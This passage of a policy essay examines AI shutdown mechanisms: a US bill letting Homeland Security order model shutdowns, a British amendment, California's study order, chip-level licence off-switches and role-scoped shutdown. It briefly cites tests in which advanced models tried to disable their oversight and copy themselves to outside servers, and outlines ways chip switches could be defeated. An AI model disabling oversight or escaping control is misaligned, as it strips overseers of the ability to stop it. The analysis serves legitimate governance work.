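Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern". The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures, including slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, but may leave them out. Lieu's office describes the ability to throttle, or slow, the system as a requirement, which goes further than the bill. The most valuable of these optional measures for the hospital is the move to a backup.

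An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This covers the danger but not the damage from stopping, which was the other half of the earlier comparison of harms. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the clause on emergency orders does not repeat that duty. A court might decide that proportionality includes the duty.

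The power to suspend a use pattern carries the greatest risk of censorship. A company must be able to block any pattern that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident or of a breach of any law or the company's own terms of service. The Secretary could order a block only after a covered incident, and the block would have to be proportionate. The First Amendment would also restrict an order aimed at lawful speech. But once a company has built the ability to block patterns, officials can informally ask it to do so, and a company that depends on government contracts may agree.

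Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers. This makes secret misuse harder, since a company's staff would have to carry out the order and would know what the government had demanded. But the company could not easily refuse, because defying an order could cost it $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At the higher rate, a company that just meets the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue from the technology would lose that amount in 25 days.

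The fines are civil, and the Secretary must allow a hearing and consider good faith. A company that kept a hospital connected for an extra hour could therefore defend that decision, whereas Anthropic risked criminal penalties if it complied only in part.

### Appeals, duration and security

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while it waits. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It could ask the court to suspend the order under its ordinary powers, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

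Keeping the order in force during an appeal is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise keep a dangerous system running for a week just by filing a petition. But the official who issued the order is also the one who reconsiders it. Under the bill, only the developer can appeal. The hospital and the bank would have to rely on the developer to appeal on their behalf, and the developer might prefer to stay on good terms with the government.

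Orders under the bill have no end date, and the bill sets no test that a company can meet in order to restart. The company must preserve the model's weights, so a restart remains technically possible, but the Secretary could leave a poorly justified order in place by doing nothing. If orders lapsed after a week unless the Secretary renewed them with fresh reasons, the government could still act at once in an emergency.

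The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. The bill exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. This exemption protects trade secrets and details of security flaws, but it also makes retaliation harder for outsiders to detect.

The bill would not require companies to protect their shutdown systems to any standard, rehearse a shutdown or verify that an order is genuine, although forging an order is one of the more likely ways to attack such a system. The rules requiring companies to have a shutdown capability are due within 90 days, but CISA would have 180 days to publish its voluntary shutdown standards, so some companies might have to design their switches three months before the guidance appears.

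### The argument for passing it

Supporters' best argument is that the government will stop models whether or not Congress passes a law, so it should do so under rules. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" in June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly argues that the United States falls back on emergency export controls and pressure behind closed doors because it has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies.

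Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such a framework days before the order reached his company. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that it finds to present unacceptable risks based on a third-party assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. H.R. 9917 provides a process and a range of remedies but does not provide for an independent assessment. The Secretary only has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who serve the same president.

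The bill also amends the Homeland Security Act but does not change export controls, so an official who wanted to avoid its conditions could still send another letter like the one in June. The supporters' argument would be much stronger if the new procedure were the only lawful way to order an emergency shutdown of a hosted model.

Many of the other arguments that Lieu's office collected are about requiring a switch more than about letting the government order its use. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares a switch to a car's brakes and expects developers who can stop their agents to release products faster and win more customers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI notes that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability,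 though a voter could support that and still object to giving the Secretary the power to use it.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute defends both the switches and the power to order a shutdown, citing controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those tests are a good reason to make sure the switches work, but they don't show that a company would refuse to use one, and the power to order a shutdown matters most when a company refuses.

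### The British amendment

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven co-sponsors, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent, and shows that the House of Commons had not considered the amendment by June 3, 2026. The bill went to the House of Lords without it. By August 14, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed a broader version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

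His amendment would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or widely deployed AI systems. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The payments agent's hidden transfer would fall far short of that. But the amendment covers people who use AI to attack networks as well as systems that act on their own, so it would deal better than the American bill with an attack by someone who had jailbroken a model.

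The British power could reach much further once triggered. An order to shut down Cloud A's data centre would stop every tenant's work. The amendment has no graduated measures and does not require the minister to choose the narrowest shutdown that would work.

It handles preparation and restart better than H.R. 9917. Operators would need secure channels for receiving orders and would have to hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report the incident and make repairs before resuming work. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The regulations could also let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves if they believed an operator was breaking these requirements or about to. Breaking them could bring up to two years in prison.

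Operators could ask the High Court to cancel or change the government's action and award compensation, but the drafting leaves it unclear which actions they could challenge this way. In Sobel's version, this right applied when officials stepped in to enforce the rules, but not to the minister's original shutdown order, which an operator would have had to challenge through ordinary judicial review. Clement-Jones's version inserts a subsection on criminal penalties but keeps the old cross-references, so the right now refers to the penalties. Parliament could easily correct this, and should do so before anyone needs to go to court urgently.

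| Question | H.R. 9917 | Clement-Jones amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident, which need not cause harm | A network breach or failure involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Evidence | The Secretary's determination | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Scope | One company's system, or a single account or use of it | A data centre or a widely deployed AI system |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State |
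| Notice | Users, as far as practicable | Parliament, within seven days; operators, in writing, after enforcement action |
| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | High Court, but unclear for the original order |
| Duration | No limit | No limit |
| Restart | No rule | After an incident report and repairs |

### California's executive order

On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order directing state agencies to report by November 16 on whether a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced AI models was feasible (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). The order does not create a kill switch, although headlines widely described it as doing so. Five days later, Newsom announced the appointment of an expert group (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading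 experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the idea goes back to SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and that the order revives parts of it. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Developers would have decided when to use that ability, but they would have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A similar law would require working switches but would not authorize California's governor to use them.

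The order also asks for advice on ways to gather and check evidence about AI risks. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the group will consider independent monitors inside AI laboratories, outside verification of companies' risk reports and wider reporting of safety incidents. If an official later wanted to order a shutdown, monitors who already knew the company's systems could check the reasons for it within hours, but H.R. 9917 does not provide for anyone in that role.

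Newsom wants California's rules to be a baseline for national standards. If several states instead adopted their own powers to order shutdowns, a developer that could not separate users by state would have to obey the strictest order everywhere, so any one of those states could cut off all of the developer's customers.

### Dependence on American systems

Foreign customers of American models depend on a government that they did not elect and that owes them little, and better American procedures would only partly solve this problem. The June order gave them no warning or transition period, and CEPA describes the anger it caused in Europe. Under H.R. 9917, a hospital in Lyon would receive notice if practicable, but it would have no right of appeal, and the Secretary would not have to weigh its patients' needs.

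Moving the computers to Europe would not remove this dependence, because the American bill applies to the company that operates the system and makes no exception for systems running abroad. The hospital would be better protected if a European company held a copy of the model's weights and ran the model on its own authority. But developers closely guard the weights of their best models, and they can't stop a copy outside their control in an emergency.

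A European kill switch would not help either. The British amendment would let a minister turn off a foreign model, and EU law requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them, but neither keeps a model running after its supplier withdraws it. To keep their services running, customers need a second supplier or a system they can run themselves, probably with weaker performance. The extra cost is reasonable for services like triage but harder to justify for a chatbot that summarises meetings.

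The objection also applies to any other country that hosts a major developer. A hospital that replaced an American hosted model with a Chinese one would depend on the Chinese government instead of the American one. But neither government could withdraw an open-weight model that the hospital had already downloaded.

### Ukraine's request to ICANN

On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, requested a shutdown across many organisations. He wrote to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of names, asking it to revoke Russia's national domains, .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke the security certificates of websites that used them, and shut down the root servers in Russia. Root servers hold the top-level directory that computers consult to find a domain. Removing .ru from that directory would have stopped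 names ending in .ru from working for most of the world as stored copies expired.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later. Some of the request was outside ICANN's power, because other organisations issue website certificates and independent operators run most of the root servers. ICANN does process changes to the root directory, but Marby's main reason for refusing to disconnect the domains was that ICANN lacked the authority. The policies that govern ICANN did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative, and it had no right to impose sanctions. Marby added that ICANN had to remain neutral, that acting on one side's demand would permanently damage trust in the system, and that people needed wide access to the internet to find reliable information.

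The lack of a mandate is the easiest of these reasons to overcome, because a legislature can grant one, as H.R. 9917 would for American companies. No institution has a comparable mandate over AI systems worldwide, and a body that claimed one without governments' agreement would be in ICANN's position.

Neutrality gives AI companies less reason than ICANN to refuse a shutdown request, because they compete with one another, choose their customers and already refuse service to some countries. An international body that held a shared shutdown mechanism would have a strong reason to stay neutral. Ukraine had been invaded, so its request was about as sympathetic as such a request can be. But if the body granted a request like it, other governments with grievances would expect the same, and countries that feared becoming targets would stay out and build systems it could not shut down.

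Removing .ru would have cut off Russian hospitals, businesses and independent journalists along with the state, while the state's hackers could have used other domains or numerical addresses. Shutting down a widely used AI model would hurt many people uninvolved in an attack in much the same way, and an attacker with a substitute model could continue.

The Russian domains, however, were not themselves attacking anyone, and disconnecting them would not have stopped the invasion. If an AI system were breaking into hospital networks and a shared mechanism could halt it within minutes, a neutral operator would find it much harder to justify refusing. ICANN's example supports denying such an operator any power to punish a country, but it is a weak argument against letting the operator stop an attack in progress.

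ICANN could refuse partly because no government had to approve its decisions. Until October 2016, the US Commerce Department, which later ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5, had to authorise every change to the root directory. The department gave up that role after years of complaints from other countries about American control. ICANN is still a Californian corporation subject to American law, so its independence has limits. But it could turn down a government's request, whereas a company that received an order under H.R. 9917 would have to comply first and appeal afterwards.

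## Off-switches built into AI chips

When a company receives a shutdown order, its staff can question, delay or refuse it. An off-switch inside the chips would remove that opportunity. It could also shut down AI systems that an order to hosted providers would miss, such as an open-weight model on a private server or a harness's fallback model.

Chips are the most likely place for a technically universal switch because few companies design them. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run large models, and a handful of others, including Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, design nearly all the rest. In the running example, Cloud A and Cloud B have separate accounts, keys and staff, but they may well buy the same chips. If the manufacturer had put a switch in those chips, whoever controlled it could stop both copies of the developer's model, and the hospital, the bank and the grid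 operator would all lose their agents.

Off-switches built into AI chips are still mainly proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have low technological readiness and no working prototypes.

### How a chip licence works

In most of the proposals, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run, in the form of an operating licence, so nobody has to send it an order to stop. The engineer James Petrie explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that this is because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

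In his design, small circuits called security blocks each control a simple but essential function of the chip, such as adding numbers or routing data. Every block goes through the same steps:

1. It generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the issuer approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
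3. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has hardwired into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The block stores only a public key, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret for writing new licences. Other versions count time instead of work, or slow the chip down when the licence runs out.

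### When the network, the issuer or the key fails

The same fault can shut down a licensed chip, which fails closed, but leave a chip running if it stops only on command, since that design fails open.

| What goes wrong | Chip that waits for a stop command | Chip that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The network or the issuer goes down | It keeps running, and nobody can stop it remotely | It runs until its allowance is used up, then stops |
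| Someone steals the signing key | The thief can stop it | The thief can keep it running |
| Someone destroys the signing key | It keeps running, and nobody can stop it remotely | It stops permanently |

With licences, an attacker who wants to cause an outage would do better to block the issuer's service or destroy the key than to steal it. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, because chips would be permanently disabled if every copy were lost. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. The manufacturer could not replace a hardwired public key in chips it had already sold, so it would have to include any spare keys in the design before the theft.

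To protect chips from network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But a longer licence also delays a deliberate shutdown. If the issuer tops up each chip daily so that it always has between six and seven days of licensed work left, the chip can survive a six-day network failure, but it will also keep running for at least six days after the issuer decides to stop it. The July intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about five days, so such chips would have kept running until after it ended, even if the issuer had decided to stop them at the start.

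The reserve is also lost in a power cut, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a blackout, the grid operator might need its scheduling agent to help restore supply, but the chips could not start without new licences, and the network that delivers them might also be down.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require an official decision to stop a company, but a regulator that issued chip licences could stop one just by failing to renew them. A budget dispute that closed the regulator's office could therefore stop every chip, unless the regulator's computers renewed licences automatically.

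### Tampering and theft

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, helped bring operating licences into the policy debate. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes that a chipmaker or regulator renew these licences periodically, and argues that this requires neither secret monitoring nor an insecure backdoor. Many chips already have some of the necessary features. A phone's processor, for example, can refuse to run software without a valid signature. But the report warns that these features need strengthening before anyone relies on them against an adversary such as a smuggler, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

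The quickest way to add an off-switch would be to change a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) estimated that existing chips could support licences within a year if they can verify firmware, prevent a return to older versions and store data securely. Based on public documents, Nvidia's H100 appeared able to do all three. Petrie (2025) acknowledged that the design might not withstand a sophisticated physical attack, since defeating one component could unlock the whole chip.

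*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate design to support international agreements on AI. It would add an auxiliary processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that one processor is easier to protect physically than many scattered circuits, but creates a single point of failure.

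Petrie's embedded design puts thousands of security blocks in each chip, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Aiming a laser or a voltage spike at one block might make it skip a check, but repeating this thousands of times on every chip would be very difficult. The blocks could also use several kinds of cryptography, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the chip.

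The design is mainly meant to stop a covert project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A government with its own chip engineers is harder to stop, particularly if it is involved in manufacturing. Petrie proposes that auditors look for hidden changes to the circuits by checking the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

The redundancy that makes the chips hard to unlock could also make them more likely to stop by accident. To use invented numbers, if each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly halting and any one halted block made the chip useless, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Petrie accepts that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects manufacturers to manage this risk as they do for the many other components in a chip. Manufacturers have long experience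 with random defects, but a design mistake would be more serious because every chip would contain it and nobody could rewire the chips.

Even an off-switch that resists attack has little effect until enough chips contain it. Petrie warns that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace existing hardware. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip contained the switch, chips without it would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. But the older chips would still exist, and an attacker would need only enough of them to run one model.

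### Who controls the licences

Petrie wants the blocks to be designed so that nobody can use them to stop legitimate work or steal data. He suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible licence issuers, but leaves open how an issuer should decide whom to license. The blocks would work the same way whether a regulator withheld a licence for safety or for revenge, so the law would have to set rules on evidence, appeals and duration, as for any other shutdown power.

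*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warns that control over computing power could concentrate political power and expose private or commercial information, and it recommends exempting small-scale computing from such controls. It also proposes that chips carry out a risky training run only after several parties approve it, as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person.

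A basic licence covers the whole chip, whatever it is computing. If the hospital's assistant and the bank's agent share chips in Cloud A, the issuer can't stop one without stopping the other. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only certain models or approved tasks. A shutdown would then affect fewer systems, but the issuer would need to know more about what customers were doing and could decide what they were allowed to compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protecting chip owners' privacy and resisting tampering by states among the unsolved problems.

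Even the basic version might worry customers, because the blocks have to send out their nonces, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes. The operator of a data centre deliberately kept off the internet might fear that other data was leaving with them.

### Nvidia's objection

At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the regulators cited unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. They also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in chips sold abroad.

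A few days later, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips contain any of the three and opposes adding them. It calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cites the Clipper Chip as a warning. It also lists machines that depend on Nvidia's processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and city traffic controls.

Most current proposals cover only advanced AI chips, not every graphics processor, so the danger under them would be smaller than the list makes it seem. But a law would have to draw that line carefully, because hospitals and weather services also use advanced chips, and a manufacturer might find it cheaper to put the same circuit in everything it sells.

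NVIDIA argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Petrie's design largely avoids this problem in the hardware by putting thousands of blocks on each chip, but all of them could still depend on one issuer for licences. An official who wrongly withheld those licences would stop the chip regardless of how many blocks it had.

Nvidia also complains that a kill switch would work without the user's knowledge and consent. Buyers would know about a licence required by a public law, but they could not refuse it and keep using the chip. In that respect, Nvidia's comparison with a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake is fair. Foreign buyers would have the most reason to object. If Washington issued the licences, it would have much the same power over Chinese data centres that the regulators had accused Nvidia of having.

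Nvidia also had a commercial reason to deny the accusation quickly, since Beijing's suspicion could have ended H20 sales. More than a year later, it still had business in China to protect. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that sales of less advanced chips to the region brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, although Nvidia tells investors to expect nothing from China. Nvidia could also benefit from a licence mechanism. Petrie suggested in 2024 that chips with one might be sold to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

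There is no public evidence that the H20 had a kill switch. But if Petrie's reading of the documents is right, a firmware update could add one to a chip sold without it, so Nvidia's denial, even if true, would not rule out a kill switch later. An owner could decline the update, but would then miss security fixes delivered with it.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act is about finding smuggled chips, which is different from being able to stop them from working. The two ideas are easy to confuse, partly because they were once part of the same plan. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design chips, intended to have regulators write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. That May, he also argued for time-limited licences in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential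 Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), and introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga. The bill directed the Commerce Department to set standards for "chip security mechanisms".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarises the permitted mechanisms as on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers, and doesn't mention any power to disable a chip. The office expected the bill to require ten more government employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

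Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main clauses of the committee's version, though she disclaims any legal expertise. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a mechanism that reliably verifies whether they have been diverted to a forbidden destination. The department would also have to require reports when the check fails or someone tampers with it. Rehman objects that audits need only be "periodic", which could give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

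Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's judgement that a tracking system would be hardest to evade if the chip itself sent a signal when it went online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Congressman Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, but he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

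If officials learned that a chip had reached China, they could prosecute the exporter or deny it further licences, but the chip would keep working. Infobae reports that Foster therefore plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced processors would have to verify an operating licence before connecting. Nvidia opposes this kind of mechanism.

Under one clause of the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have to assess "enhanced" security mechanisms within two years of enactment and could require them up to two years after finishing the assessment. A future Secretary of Commerce might try to use this clause to go beyond tracking and demand a remote off-switch. Whether that was lawful would depend on the final wording, but the clauses Rehman quotes require verifying whether a chip has been diverted, not disabling it.

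Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026 but was likely to. Eastland reports that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Support had grown during a scandal over Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed helped supply China with restricted chips.

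On November 30, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced wider export checks as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, prepared to testify (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets Nvidia verify a chip's identity and location during government inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, but that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who do not comply.

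### Dividing the power to issue licences

To make chip licences less dangerous, Petrie recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can unlock only one batch. But if a single regulator holds all the keys, a wrong decision or a service failure can still stop every batch. Removing that risk requires more than one issuer, each independent of the others.

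If each owner licensed its own chips, one cloud provider's mistake would not affect another provider, and no foreign government could stop either of them by withholding a licence. Stolen chips would become useless once their allowance ran out, because the thief could not renew it. But an owner who wanted to run a dangerous system would license the chips for it, and so would an owner who had not noticed the danger, as happened with OpenAI in July. An owner could also keep issuing licences for chips it had secretly sold to a smuggler. Licensing by owner protects well against theft, but it gives up the power to stop somebody else's AI system, which is the purpose of a universal switch.

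Giving each owner a separate key would also make the chips harder to manufacture. In Petrie's main design, the public key is part of the chip's physical layout, so all chips made from the same pattern share it. The manufacturer would have to either alter the pattern for each customer or write the key into the chip afterwards. Petrie prefers hardwiring because it reduces the risk that someone will set the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. The manufacturer could instead hardwire one master key that certified each owner's key, but whoever held the master key would again be a single point of failure.

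If licensing were divided by country, a French or European issuer could license the chips in a Lyon hospital, which would protect the hospital from a decision in Washington. That issuer could still mistakenly stop every licensed chip in its territory. It would also license anything its own government wanted to run, so other countries could not use the mechanism against that government. The United States would be unlikely to give a licensing key to a country it was trying to stop from getting advanced chips, and countries without a key would have another reason to build their own chips.

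Governments could share control of chips, as in the multi-party proposal by Sastry and colleagues, but the risks depend on how many of them have to agree. If every government has to sign each licence, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, the chips keep working through a refusal or an outage, but a single lenient government or stolen key can keep a dangerous system running. Requiring some but not all of the signatures reduces both risks without eliminating either.

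Joint approval would also have to be largely automatic. By the figures in one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day, would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could agree on the rules for issuing licences, but nobody could review each one. An error in those rules, or a flaw in the security block that all the chips used, could stop chips in every participating country.

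Sastry and colleagues' proposal avoids much of this burden because it requires joint approval only for risky training runs, which are few enough for people to consider one at a time. The hospital, the bank and the grid operator could keep using existing models while governments argued about whether to approve the next training run. But controls on training would not stop models already causing harm, like those behind the July intrusion.

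## Role-scoped shutdown

If each owner licenses its own chips, owners are protected from one another, but nobody can stop somebody else's AI system. Role-scoped shutdown applies the same tradeoff to every kind of kill switch. Each party can stop what it is responsible for, and a stop command takes effect in another trust domain only if that domain has agreed to accept it. The bank in the running example can halt its payments agent in half a dozen ways, none of which affects the hospital's triage assistant, even though both agents depend on the same copy of the same model.

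### Where the principle comes from

The principle follows largely from two older rules of computer security. One is the rule of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, a program or user should hold only the permissions its job requires. The ability to stop a system is one such permission, and the bank's duty officer needs it for the payments agent but not for the triage assistant. If she held it for both, a thief who stole her credentials could shut down a casualty ward's assistant, and she could do the same by accident if she chose the wrong name from a menu.

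The other rule, separation of duties, keeps one person from completing a sensitive act alone. At a bank, for example, one employee enters a large transfer and another approves it. When a shutdown crosses organizational boundaries, the knowledge needed to decide is usually split between the organizations. The bank may have evidence that an agent is dangerous, but only the hospital knows how many patients are waiting and whether nurses can rank them by hand.

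These rules don't exclude a universal switch by themselves. If a government created an office to stop every AI system in an emergency, least privilege would give that office the power to do it. The principle of role-scoped shutdown therefore also needs the premise that nobody can do such a job responsibly. The evidence is that people who control shared systems often don't know who depends on those systems. Viasat did not know that its modems served a large wind farm, and no procedure required the Commerce Department to estimate how much its June 12 order would harm Anthropic's customers. Someone who thinks a grave enough emergency could excuse that ignorance will reject both the premise and the principle.

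The principle restricts shutdown commands but still lets any party withhold its own service. A payment network may reject the bank's transfers without the bank's consent, and the developer may stop answering the bank's requests. Role-scoped shutdown therefore removes shared commands and keys but not shared suppliers, and a developer that withdraws a model from everyone is still using a universal switch. A regulator can also legally order a shutdown without the owner's consent, but the owner must carry out the order with its own switch.

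A kill switch needs rules about who may use it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people may interrupt AI agents, argues that the law must specify what triggers a stop, who may order it over whose objection, and whose knowledge counts in starting or contesting it. It finds the emerging law on AI deeply deficient by this measure. Role-scoped shutdown gives the authority to order a stop, by default, to whoever runs the system.

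### Emergency stops with a limited reach

Factory engineers have long had to decide how much machinery one emergency stop should halt. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, calls this the button's "span of control". The span normally covers the whole machine. Designers may divide a production line into several spans if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. To set the boundaries, they consider how much of the line a worker at the button can see and whether that worker could recognise a danger there.

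The standard also has rules for lines where different buttons stop different sections. Workers must be able to tell which section a button stops. Pressing it must not create a hazard in another section or prevent another button from working. A shutdown console for AI agents could meet the first rule by listing everything a command will stop before asking the operator to confirm it.

The factory comparison only partly supports limited stops. The standard's default is the wider stop, and designers need a reason to choose a narrower one. A factory also usually has one owner, and its machines stay in place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July moved through systems belonging to at least four owners, and no worker at one button could have seen all of those systems.

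### Separate kill switches in trading

Stock markets offer a closer precedent, because trading software acts faster than people can follow and its orders reach systems that other companies own. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When trading began, that server ran an abandoned program that kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

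Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which set off the old program on those as well. Knight already had a duty to prevent this under a federal rule, in force for about a year, that required brokers to control the orders they sent to exchanges. Its failure shows that the firm at fault may be the least able to act, which is a reason to give several parties their own switches.

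Regulators and exchanges moved in that direction. Under EU rules that took effect in January 2018, a trading firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange, and must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. A broker that gives clients direct access to a market must be able to block a client's orders. An exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member has lost the technical means to do so. US exchanges have also introduced kill switches that cut off one member. (Market-wide trading halts exist too, as a separate tool.)

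With such a switch, an exchange could have cut Knight off while everyone else went on trading. But Knight was sending orders to several exchanges, and each saw only its own share, so an exchange that waited for Knight to pass a preset limit might have acted late or not at all. A company whose tools an AI agent uses has the same problem, because it sees only the requests the agent sends it.

### What each role can stop

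The table below applies the principle to the parties around an AI agent. Each speed is the time from the decision to stop, and most are rough estimates. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's Control Room, which covers only the company's own research, and the five-hour figure comes from the June 12 order.

| Role | What it can stop | How fast | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own session or task | Seconds, if the stop works from outside the model | Half-finished work; the agent's other sessions continue |
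| Deploying organisation | Its own agents, with their credentials and machines | Seconds to minutes, or until a credential expires | Staff must take over the work; agents that share a component may fail |
| Tool or data provider | An agent's or customer's requests to its own service | At the next request | The agent may turn to another provider |
| Model developer | Output for one account, or a whole model | 35 seconds at best; days if it has lost track of copies | All of a customer's agents may stop; withdrawing a model affects every customer |
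| Cloud host | One customer's machines or account | Minutes | The customer's other software there stops too; copies on other clouds continue |
| Regulator | Nothing directly; it orders another party to act | About five hours in June 2026 | Depends on the order and on how precisely the company can carry it out |

Shutdowns by parties further down the table generally have larger side effects, because those parties know less about the individual agent. The user knows which task has gone wrong, while the cloud host may see only a rented machine and have to stop everything on it. The parties should therefore act roughly in table order, with later ones stepping in when earlier ones can't or won't. The tool provider is an exception, because it controls the service where the damage would occur and can refuse a single agent without stopping anything else.

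### Ending a session

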